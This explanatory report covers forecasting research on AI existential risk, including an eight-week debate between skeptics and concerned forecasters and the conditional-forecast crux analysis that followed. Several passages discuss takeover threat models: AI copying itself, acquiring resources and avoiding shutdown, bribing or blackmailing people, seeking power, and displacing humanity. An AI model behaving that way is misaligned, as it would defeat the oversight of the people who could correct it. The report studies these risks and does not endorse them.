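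Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster, took part in the tournament, and his account appears in the comments on Hadshar's post. He thought a couple of weeks of discussion was enough, although it continued for nearly three months. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability, but the organisers asked each participant to cover at least 15 questions and encouraged them to look at more.

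McCluskey found that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as the same hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He clearly succeeded in persuading only one person, who had believed that nobody knew how a machine could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey told him about the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality, this person accepted that the problem might be solvable.

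In that exchange, the teammate changed his mind after learning one fact from McCluskey, and it concerned what AI could do, not whether it would be dangerous. McCluskey guessed that about half of the remaining disagreement on his team came from different views of how powerful AI would become this century. If he was right, better discussion of AI progress might have narrowed the gap further. But he also saw little sign that either group knew much about the subject that he didn't, and he wondered whether most of the changes of mind were "the blind leading the blind".

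The tournament's results therefore do not rule out that superforecasters would have become more worried, or experts less worried, if they had really absorbed each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller debate that the organisers ran the next spring, in which participants spent much longer on AI alone.

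## An eight-week debate between skeptical and concerned forecasters

The writer Scott Alexander suggested on Astral Codex Ten that many people in the tournament "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before". He thought this might include some of the AI experts, such as those who built robot arms. He doubted that even a smart person could absorb the subject in a couple of months of discussion that also covered a dozen other questions. He did not think this fully explained the disagreement, which he called real and strong. Other readers instead suspected that the experts had spent too much time with people who shared their worldview and too little with thoughtful skeptics.

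The Forecasting Research Institute tested both suspicions in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven skeptics and eleven people worried about AI spent eight weeks on AI risk alone. At the end, the median concerned participant's probability of an AI catastrophe was still more than 150 times the median skeptic's.

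### How the debate worked

The organisers recruited the skeptics from the tournament. Each had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with good explanations and a cooperative manner. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts.

The organisers wanted the concerned group to consist of people who would probably put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew a lot about AI. Several of these people had strong public records on short-range questions, so the groups differed less in forecasting skill than one might expect.

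The skeptics prepared by reading Holden Karnofsky's series *Most Important Century* and other material on AI risk recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded. Most of them also attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency. The organisers did not assign the concerned group a matching list of skeptical reading.

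Most of the debate took place on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had an hour-long one-on-one call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in on the forum a few times when exchanges became combative.

The organisers asked participants to work 3 to 10 hours a week and paid for up to 10, or 80 hours over the eight weeks. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics also had the reading and the question sessions, so the project was a much better test of whether skeptics lacked background than of whether concerned participants did.

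### How far the estimates moved

Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Skeptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
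| Skeptics, range | 0.0000001–3% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Concerned, range | 4–65% | 2.4–55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log odds. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Reaching the concerned group's starting median of 25% would have required a ratio of about 330. Even this small rise may not reflect a real trend, because the skeptics' mean fell. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another raised an estimate only to correct a typing error.

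Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six gave policy news as the reason. OpenAI had released GPT-4 just before the project began, and politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of them lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. Another went from 25% to 20%, the same change as in the group's median.

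Only one of the other three clearly became less worried because of an argument or fact about the danger itself, namely how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet the organisers' definition of existential catastrophe, and the last gave no reason.

The policy news may also have led some concerned participants to consider factors they had overlooked. One, whose forecast fell from 21% to 18%, admitted to having largely left regulation out of earlier estimates. But skeptics had argued throughout the project that people would respond to dangerous AI, so either the debate or the news could have prompted this change.

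In the comments on *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, the organisers' summary of the project, a reader named Ryan also criticised the definition of catastrophe. He estimated that it covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes he expects from AI, because it leaves out cases where AI systems take permanent control of the future while the economy grows and millions of people stay alive. The organisers replied that they had struggled to define such outcomes precisely, and that their concerned advisers had thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

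They also asked about a less extreme disaster, in which AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median concerned participant gave this a 32% chance by 2100, and the median skeptic gave it 1%. The difficulty of killing the last survivors, which skeptics also raised in the tournament, could therefore account for roughly 30% of the gap in log odds.

In 2025, the journal *Risk Analysis* published a peer-reviewed paper on this work, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. According to the abstract on the Wharton School's *Philip Eyrikson Tetlock* page, the paper covers two studies, and neither AI experts nor expert forecasters changed their long-term risk estimates.

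Other adversarial collaborations rarely end with a clear change of mind either. Isch, Clark and Tetlock (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% said that they or their opponents had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars in these projects usually design a study together and see the results. The AI forecasters had no experiment to run, and their only new evidence during the eight weeks came from the news.

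### Whether each side could state the other's case

The organisers ended with a survey to check whether the skeptics, after 80 hours on the project, understood what worried the concerned group. They asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, then compared each group's own arguments with the other group's version of them. The names below are aliases that Rosenberg and colleagues gave the participants.

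| Argument | From someone on that side | From someone on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone is hard | "the difficulty of killing everybody" (Gus) | "Killing everyone is very hard" (Zoe) |
| The case for danger is only theoretical | "thought experiments not evidence" (Gus) | "without any direct empirical evidence" (Stella) |
| Alignment is difficult | "Alignment is probably a hard technical problem" (Riley) | "Alignment is unsolved/unsolvable" (Kim) |
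| Developers have reasons to be careless | "strong economic/political/academic incentives to move forward" (Riley) | "There will be incentives to push away from caution" (Ash) |

Some participants could argue the other side's case. For example, Blake, a skeptic, wrote as an exasperated member of the concerned group and complained that skeptics had provided "no convincing argument as to why instrumental convergence shouldn't be an existential concern".

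Skeptics argued that 2100 is too soon to expect AI capable of causing extinction, but this is missing from the organisers' list of arguments that concerned participants made on the skeptics' behalf. Some concerned participants had still absorbed part of the argument. Quentin, for example, called the delay in integrating AI into the economy the skeptics' most interesting and helpful point.

Skeptics in turn left out the argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the results thought this omission was important, but the organisers quote only one concerned participant who made this argument in the survey, so it may not have been central for most of the concerned group.

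Skeptics were also much more likely than concerned participants to say that one of the best arguments for concern was precaution, the idea that people should prepare for a terrible outcome even if it is unlikely. Someone can accept this argument without raising their estimate of the risk. Most concerned participants claimed instead that the outcome is fairly likely.

The test was also less strict than it could have been. The organisers judged for themselves whether the summaries matched. They asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but not whether it understood them. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied and one was dissatisfied, while six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some added that the other group had misunderstood their arguments or had its facts wrong.

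A participant can also name the right arguments without understanding how they work. Flint, a skeptic, asked during the project why anyone should assume that an AI would be relentlessly hostile. Xander, on the concerned side, argued that an AI would not have to hate people to kill them, because it could have other uses for the resources they depend on. A one-line survey answer cannot show whether Flint had understood this point and still found it unconvincing. A more informative test would have asked participants to answer objections on the other side's behalf, and had people from that side grade the answers without knowing who wrote them.

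Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against the unfamiliarity explanation "moderate" in one part of the report and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems right. Alexander had suspected ignorance of the main arguments, but few of the skeptics can have been unaware of them after 80 hours. They may still have lacked a deeper understanding that takes years to develop. That understanding is harder to test for and to distinguish from agreement with the arguments.

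### When powerful AI arrives and when it takes over

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also surveyed both groups about the longer-term future. They defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, which is close to many definitions of AGI. The median skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

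The organisers asked participants in what year, if ever, they expected to agree that AI had displaced humans as the main force determining the future. To meet this standard, AI had to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other animals in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Three skeptics answered "never".

If an existential catastrophe from AI requires powerful AI, we can divide each group's final risk estimate by its estimated chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100.

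| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| Implied chance of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives by 2100 | 0.13% | 23% |

The gap is as large in the last row as in the row above, so differing views on whether powerful AI will arrive this century explain none of the disagreement about risk.

The groups could still disagree about when this century powerful AI will arrive. A forecaster who expects it around 2035 and one who expects it around 2080 might both give a 90% chance that it arrives by 2100. The organisers did not ask for a median arrival date, but they did ask for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%. The highest forecast from a skeptic (11.2%) was below the lowest from a concerned participant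 (15%). The skeptics either expected powerful AI much later in the century or expected it to change the economy much more slowly.

In their written explanations and three follow-up calls, skeptics gave several reasons why powerful AI might take centuries to displace humans. They expected a "long tail" of important tasks that AI could not do, as has happened with self-driving cars. They also pointed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that physical skills are often harder to automate than abstract reasoning, and argued that an AI would need physical abilities to gain control of resources. Two thought that more text would improve AI only to a limited extent, and said they would expect faster progress if it could learn from sensory data as people do.

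Skeptics also thought people might choose not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. Their median estimate of the chance that this would happen by 2100 was about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group. Others imagined AI remaining a tool like the internet, or people and AI gradually merging.

Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would quickly speed up further AI research. They also did not think the AI would need robots, because it could act through computer systems, or bribe or blackmail people into acting for it.

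These are partly disagreements about AI timelines, but the 405 years between 2045 and 2450 do not measure how far apart the groups were on when AGI would arrive. The question was about when AI would displace humans, so a skeptic might expect vastly superhuman AI by 2150 and still answer 2450, or "never", because they think people will keep it under control. Ryan asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that served their interests, or slowly turned themselves into artificial minds. The organisers conceded that their displacement question was "highly imperfect" and said they wished they had asked about superintelligent abilities instead.

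Many concerned participants also seem to have distinguished displacement from catastrophe. Their median date for displacement was 2045, but their median risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%. Either they expected some forms of displacement to go well, or they expected humanity to survive in a world that AI controls.

The organisers report these dates from a single survey, so we cannot tell whether eight weeks of debate brought the two groups' timelines closer together. The timelines might have converged even though the risk estimates hardly moved, since Quentin, for one, found the skeptics' point about delays helpful.

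### Severe harm over a thousand years

Skeptics thought that AI might eventually become dangerous. The survey also covered a wider set of severe harms, including human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The table gives the median chance that AI causes at least one of these harms in each period.

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
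|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Never in these 1,000 years | 70% | 60% |

If skeptics put the chance of avoiding all these harms at 70% and the concerned group puts it at 60%, their forecasts for at least one harm are 30% and 40%. These totals are approximate because medians need not add up. The skeptics' medians for the three periods sum to about 40%, which would match the concerned group's total.

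The skeptics' forecasts imply an annual risk of about 0.10% before 2100, 0.12% in the following century, and only 0.02% after that, although Rosenberg and colleagues describe the skeptics as spreading their probability more evenly over the thousand years. The skeptics seem to expect the most dangerous period within the next two centuries, and to think it will begin more slowly and last longer than the concerned group does. James, a skeptic, said his view of the risk would be substantially different for the 22nd century or later, because AI would have had time to become far more capable and then to go wrong.

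The groups' totals were similar, but they also disagreed about what the harm would be. The concerned group's median chance that AI would deliberately cause human extinction before 2100 was 12%, 600 times the skeptics' 0.02%. For extinction as an unintended result of what AI does, the medians were 3% and 0.01%. The groups were much closer on extinction through human misuse of AI (0.5% and 0.03%), and skeptics gave the higher estimate for misuse causing a large fall in well-being (4%, against the concerned group's 2%).

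The two groups therefore disagreed most about disasters caused by an AI's own goals, which are the subject of the arguments about alignment and instrumental convergence. The skeptics had just spent eight weeks discussing these arguments. If their estimates were low mainly because they had been unfamiliar with the arguments, the estimates for these disasters had the most room to rise.

Several skeptics objected to being seen as unworried. Gus considered 1% a high risk, and another skeptic saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity than to a 25% chance.

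### Slow change and long arguments

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. Skeptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly and that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, so people who predict humanity's end within decades should have to prove it. Concerned participants pointed out that many large mammals died out when humans reached new continents. They thought it more surprising to claim that people would flourish alongside something much more intelligent than themselves.

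The groups also split the problem into steps differently. Skeptics tended to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. If there are four and each has a 30% chance, the risk is less than 1% (0.3⁴). Teshi, a concerned participant, called this "default-success" reasoning and contrasted it with "default-failure" reasoning, which lists the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. If there are four and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is 41% and the risk is 59%.

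Both calculations are valid, and two people who know the same considerations can still choose different calculations. Carlsmith's report uses the first, which can push an estimate too low, as he warned. The second can push it too high in the same way. Asking each participant to estimate the risk both ways would show how much of the disagreement comes from this choice.

Skeptics also gave less weight to arguments with several theoretical steps. Blake told a concerned participant that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". Gus distrusted thought experiments because he had debated so many at university. Skeptics also commonly thought that instrumental convergence might be real, but that nobody had shown it happening. Most of the concerned group did not consider their case especially complicated. As Wesley put it, people are trying to build something powerful enough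 to kill everyone if it wanted to, and do not know how to control what it would want.

Rosenberg and colleagues treat these as differences in worldview that go beyond AI. One reader of the results objected that no one had checked whether the concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold.

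Another reader suggested that the difference follows from the positions themselves, because people who predict an unprecedented event have to explain why the future will differ from the past, while people who expect continuity can point to history. On this view, a skeptic who became convinced would start using theoretical arguments too. The organisers agree that they do not yet know whether the difference would appear in other debates, or whether it comes from professional training, personality or something else.

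If the difference does go beyond AI, it helps explain why reading had so little effect. Someone who thinks long arguments about the future nearly always fail will give each new one a likelihood ratio close to 1, however well they understand it. That belief is partly a claim about history, which researchers could test by collecting past predictions that relied on long chains of theory and checking how often they came true. They could then show both groups the results. Until then, part of what looks like a clash of worldviews may come from neither group knowing this track record.

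### Size, loyalty and selection

With only 11 people on each side, each group's median is one person's estimate. The two groups were also less distinct than their medians imply. By the end, the most worried skeptic gave a 2% chance of catastrophe and the least worried concerned participant gave 2.4%, while the highest estimate within the skeptical group was 20,000 times the lowest. The medians show that there was no large general shift, but they reveal little about superforecasters or AI safety researchers in general. According to the abstract of the *Risk Analysis* paper, research is also needed on whether the results hold for other experts and topics.

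Group loyalty may have kept people from changing their minds. The organisers sorted participants into two named sides, and others on a participant's side could read what that participant wrote on the forum. Participants also said a change of mind among their own peers would influence them far more than one among people on the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a change of mind by someone participants trust would suggest that new evidence had appeared, but they could not rule out a wish to fit in.

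One commenter argued that the concerned group had a stronger motive to hold on to its views than the superforecasters did. If people who work on AI safety are right about the risk, they are doing some of the most important work in history, which gives them a strong reason to keep believing it, whereas a superforecaster loses little by going from 0.1% to 2%. This argument may underestimate how much superforecasters value their reputation for not being carried away by dramatic predictions. The concerned group was also the one whose estimates fell, so any such motive did not stop its members from making revisions that made their work seem less urgent.

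The main limit on the conclusions is how the skeptics were selected. The organisers chose people who had given estimates below 1% in a tournament where they could already hear the case for danger, which excluded anyone whom those arguments had persuaded to go above 1%. The project therefore shows that more study did not change the minds of people who had already heard a good deal and remained unconvinced, but not how often the arguments persuade people new to them.

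Readers of the results disagreed about how much this matters. One, who had worked on the tournament, pointed out that its superforecasters had not been chosen for skepticism and had barely changed their forecasts either. He thought the two results together showed that the arguments do not persuade typical superforecasters. Another replied that failing to convince people chosen for their disagreement is much weaker evidence than failing to convince people chosen at random. One of the two domain experts in the skeptical group took a middle view, arguing that the skeptics could have started low and then risen by a few points as they found flaws in their reasoning, so it is informative that they did not.

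The tournament cannot fully make up for this weakness because, as Alexander originally complained, its superforecasters split their time among dozens of questions. To test his explanation directly, researchers would need to recruit superforecasters who had never studied AI risk, regardless of their initial estimates, and randomly assign half of them to eight weeks of reading and debate.

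## Splitting a disagreement with conditional forecasts

After eight weeks of debate, the skeptics and the concerned participants still gave very different estimates of AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked both groups for conditional forecasts to find out whether they expected different events or disagreed about what the same events would mean.

The answer also shows how much estimates of risk depend on timelines. If skeptics agreed that fast progress would be deadly and only doubted that it would happen, the disagreement about risk would result from a disagreement about timelines.

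### How much an answer would change one forecast

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into 37 questions, nearly all about events by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 questions and about an hour on each of the other four. They estimated the chance that the event (C) happens and the chance that, if it does, AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (U). The organisers then calculated the risk if C does not happen, since a person's two conditional estimates, weighted by the chances that C does and does not happen, must average out to her current estimate of U.

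Suppose a concerned forecaster puts the risk at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. She would lower her risk estimate to 6.2% if the event happened and raise it to 29.7% if it did not. Her estimate has a 20% chance of falling by 18.8 points and an 80% chance of rising by 4.7 points, so the expected size of the change is about 7.5 points (0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7).

This simple measure treats a move from 0.1% to 1.1% like a move from 25% to 26%, although the first is an elevenfold increase. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore define value of information (VOI) with logarithms:

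VOI = P(C) × D[P(U if C), P(U)] + P(not C) × D[P(U if not C), P(U)]

D[p, q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. A forecaster's log score depends on the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, and VOI is the improvement in log score that she expects from learning the answer to C. She would gain the most from learning U itself, so the organisers also express VOI as a percentage of that maximum. The table shows both measures for the 25% forecaster and for a skeptic who starts at 1%, using base-10 logarithms.

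| | Concerned forecaster | Skeptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of the event | 20% | 20% |
| Risk if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it does not | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Expected absolute change | 7.5 points | 0.95 points |
| VOI | 0.013 | 0.0023 |
| VOI as a share of the maximum | About 5% | About 9.5% |

The concerned forecaster expects their forecast to move eight times as many percentage points as the skeptic's, but relative to the most each could learn, the skeptic's question is nearly twice as informative.

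These two examples match the typical participant's best question. Half of the concerned group had at least one question worth 5.3% or more of the maximum, and half of the skeptics had one worth 9.5% or more. A question worth 5% on the logarithmic measure can still be well worth asking, because the expected change in the forecast, in percentage points, can be a larger share of its maximum. If the 25% forecaster learned whether a catastrophe would happen, her expected change would be 37.5 points, and 7.5 points is a fifth of that.

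Many questions had zero value of information (VOI) for the people who answered them. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the published data and code for the project, gives the example of Eve, a skeptic who put the risk at 3%. She gave a 15% chance of a yes to a question about deadly AI-driven cyberattacks, but the question had zero VOI for her because a yes would have left her risk forecast at 3%.

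### How much an answer would close a gap

A question can be informative to one person without bringing two people together. Value of discrimination (VOD) is the expected reduction in their disagreement once they know the answer. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement by adding what each person would gain in log score by adopting the other's estimate, if the other is right. For estimates a and b, the sum simplifies to:

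gap = (a − b) × (log odds of a − log odds of b)

VOD = gap now − [c × gap if C happens + (1 − c) × gap if C does not happen]

Here c is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for C. The organisers calculate it by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds. The two expect to end up closer together if the VOD is positive and further apart if it is negative.

In the report's example, Alice is 99% sure that AGI will arrive and gives a 60% chance of an AI catastrophe whether or not it does. Bob gives AGI a 1% chance. He agrees that the risk is 60% if AGI arrives but puts it at 0.4% if it doesn't, so his overall estimate is 1%. The gap between their estimates is now 1.28. It would fall to zero if AGI arrived and rise to about 1.53 if it didn't. The compromise between their AGI forecasts is 50%, which makes the expected gap about 0.77, roughly 40% smaller than it is now.

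Alice and Bob get this result because they disagree strongly about whether AGI will arrive. People should not expect their own estimates to rise or fall on average, so if two people give an event the same probability, they cannot expect its outcome to bring them closer together. VOD can therefore be high only when they disagree about how likely the event is.

### The best shared crux

The strongest shared crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. There were 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant. For 49 of them, a version of this question would have narrowed the disagreement by 2030 more than any other. The next best question ranked first for only seven pairs.

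The organisers illustrate it with a pair whose result was the median.

| | Blake, skeptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The compromise probability of the finding is 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by this probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, about one point below the current 22.7. On the logarithmic measure, the gap shrinks by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that percentage to the current gap and so report a slightly larger fall, to 21.48 points. By either measure, the best shared crux would close about 5% of the disagreement.

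If evaluators found these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would grow, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. The gap is expected to narrow because, in the more likely case, evaluators find nothing by 2030 and Yael becomes less worried. Even the one-point fall depends on using the compromise probability. Under Yael's own forecast of 31.5%, her estimate would not change on average.

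Blake was less responsive to the finding than most skeptics. The median skeptic would have raised their estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but gave the finding only a 1% chance of occurring.

Concerned participants disagreed about whether the METR finding would be bad news. Xander would have added 10 percentage points to a baseline of 35% because it would imply shorter timelines. Zoe would have been a little less worried because it would show that evaluators were doing their job well enough to catch the problem. Riley could not tell which effect would be larger. James, a skeptic, said the systems might only barely have the three abilities, and that such a finding would probably lead people to work harder on safeguards.

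### What would change each side's mind

Apart from this shared crux, the two groups found different questions informative. The table gives each group's median answers. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first if the event happens by 2030 and then if it does not.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
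| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 24% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
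| Top superforecasters expect technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| AI deliberately sways a democratic election | 2% | 20% / 21% | 0.3% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Most of the concerned group's best questions were about alignment, such as whether researchers would solve it and whether evaluators would find AI systems behaving dangerously. Skeptics were more interested in demonstrations, such as an AI swaying an election or developers having to shut down a system that was seeking power. Many skeptics also thought killing everyone would be very hard, so they cared about progress in lethal technology. A theoretical solution to alignment would have removed most of the concerned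 group's worry but left the median skeptic's estimate unchanged. People who never expected AI systems to have dangerous goals have little reason to lower their estimate of the risk when someone finds a way to prevent such goals.

Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Seven of the nine skeptics who considered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their forecasts at all. Gus explained that these researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so the effect on his forecast would depend on why they had changed their minds.

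That question also widened the expected gap the most. Riley put the risk at 30%, and would move to 15% if the researchers became less worried and to about 34% if they did not. Claire put it at 0.0000001% either way. Claire gave the researchers a much lower chance of becoming less worried than Riley did, so under the compromise forecast Riley would probably become more worried, and the expected gap grew from 30 points to about 33.

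Many milestones in AI ability were weak cruxes. The groups nearly agreed on how likely AI was to write long, bug-free programs by 2030, and skeptics gave AI a higher chance of solving novel mathematical problems than concerned participants did (20% against 10%). The concerned group gave higher chances to advances in robotics and to AI that writes and deploys new AI software. But even those events would have changed the median skeptic's estimate of the risk by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Showing skeptics evidence that AI will progress quickly over the next few years would therefore have done little to close the gap on risk.

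One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, a likely sign of transformative AI. For the concerned group, it had a higher VOI than any question about 2030 (8.9% of the maximum for the median participant), but it was no better at reducing disagreement. Forecasters can agree that transformative AI will arrive early and still disagree about whether that is bad news. Across both groups, ten people said such growth would make them more worried, eight said less worried and four said it would make no difference. Stella saw it as evidence that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others saw it as a sign that dangerous AI was on its way.

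### Why small numbers leave little room

Someone whose risk estimate is near zero can expect only small changes to it, because the chance of an event multiplied by the risk if it happens can't exceed the current estimate. A skeptic at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to any event that would raise their estimate to 1%, and at most a 0.5% chance to one that would raise it to the concerned group's 20%. Skeptics therefore could not have named a likely event that would make them very worried without contradicting their own forecasts.

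For this reason, Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for "red flags", events that would change an estimate a great deal, however unlikely. The median skeptic would raise their estimate to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the first killing at least 10,000 people or doing $1 billion of damage, and the second ten times as large. Skeptics gave this about a 0.2% chance. The thirteenfold rise would be a large response to evidence, but it would still leave the skeptic below the least worried member of the concerned group.

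This question also shows how unstable conditional forecasts can be. When concerned participants assumed that escalating disasters would happen, their median forecast rose to 37% in the ten-minute version but fell to 17% in the longer one. Changes in wording may explain some of the difference. Participants may also have had time in the longer version to consider that early disasters could frighten governments into acting.

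Another weakness is that people picture different things when they assume the same event. A participant who expects dangerous AI may imagine a system that resists a government's attempts to shut it down, while a skeptic imagines one that meets the question's criteria only on a technicality. Their answers would differ even if they agreed about what each system would mean. Most participants also seem to have treated an event as a clue about the world, not just as a cause. If they became more worried on hearing that governments had passed strict AI laws, they would not necessarily think the laws were harmful, because governments might have passed them in response to something alarming.

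The organisers tested only one event at a time, so several cruxes together might close much more than 5% of the gap. They also found that, apart from a few questions at the top, the rankings could easily have been different with a different 11 people on each side. Some questions scored badly because of their wording. Both groups considered instrumental convergence important, but four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it would not have changed the median participant's forecast in either group. One concerned participant, Ume, thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce.

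Conditional forecasts can show where people disagree, but not whether missing background caused the disagreement. If Blake would barely change his forecast on learning that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown, he may have judged the danger carefully, or he may not know an argument for why those abilities matter. The second explanation is less likely once he has spent 80 hours working on the subject.

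### Looking for better questions

The weak results might mean that the organisers had not found the right questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find better ones by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described a path of events that would make extinction more likely, often with stages around 2030, 2050 and 2070. At each stage, they estimated how much the event would change their forecast. The method is called a conditional tree because a diagram of the path branches at each event, depending on whether it happens.

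McCaslin and colleagues wrote 75 questions from the interviews and asked eight superforecasters from the skeptical side of the debate to rate them quickly. They then compared a smaller set with ten of the most popular AI questions on Metaculus and Manifold Markets, a prediction market. For questions about 2030, the ones from the interviews were on average nine times as informative (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

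| Question | Average VOI, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.55% |
| AI systems seek power and developers try to shut them down | 1.59% |
| Best popular question: success in aligning superhuman AI | 0.28% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test | 0.27% |
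| AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 0.14% |

The comparison is somewhat biased towards the interview questions, because the same eight people had already helped to choose them for their high ratings and nobody wrote the popular questions with extinction in mind. With only eight raters, one strong opinion could also produce a high average, as happened with the second question in the table. The interview questions' advantage is still large enough to suggest that asking experts directly produces more useful questions about risk.

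Nearly half of the popular questions (48%) were about how fast AI will advance, compared with 36% of the questions from the interviews. Only 7% of the popular questions were about harms from AI, compared with 20% of the interview questions. People who follow the popular questions may therefore learn a lot about timelines but little that would change their estimate of the risk. For the superforecasters, even a question about human-level AI had a very low value of information (VOI).

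McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 concerned experts, who put the chance of extinction at 16.8% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. Much as in the debate, the experts were more interested in advanced abilities and alignment, while the superforecasters were more interested in concrete harms. Large-scale deaths with an ineffective response moved the superforecasters most, multiplying their estimates by 23 on average. Starting from 0.25%, that would take them to about 6%, roughly a third of the experts' average. So even if better questions identified events that would make superforecasters much more worried, the two groups could still be far from agreement.

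### Risk in a slow world and a fast one

Conditional forecasts can also assume a whole course of AI progress instead of one event. In its 2026 survey on major risks, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the expert panel for the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, first assuming slow progress to 2030 and then rapid progress. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one.

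| Median expert's risk of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress raises the risk by giving society less time to adapt. The ratio is largest for the nearest deadline, presumably because a slow start still leaves time for dangerous AI to appear before 2050 or 2100 but little time before 2030.

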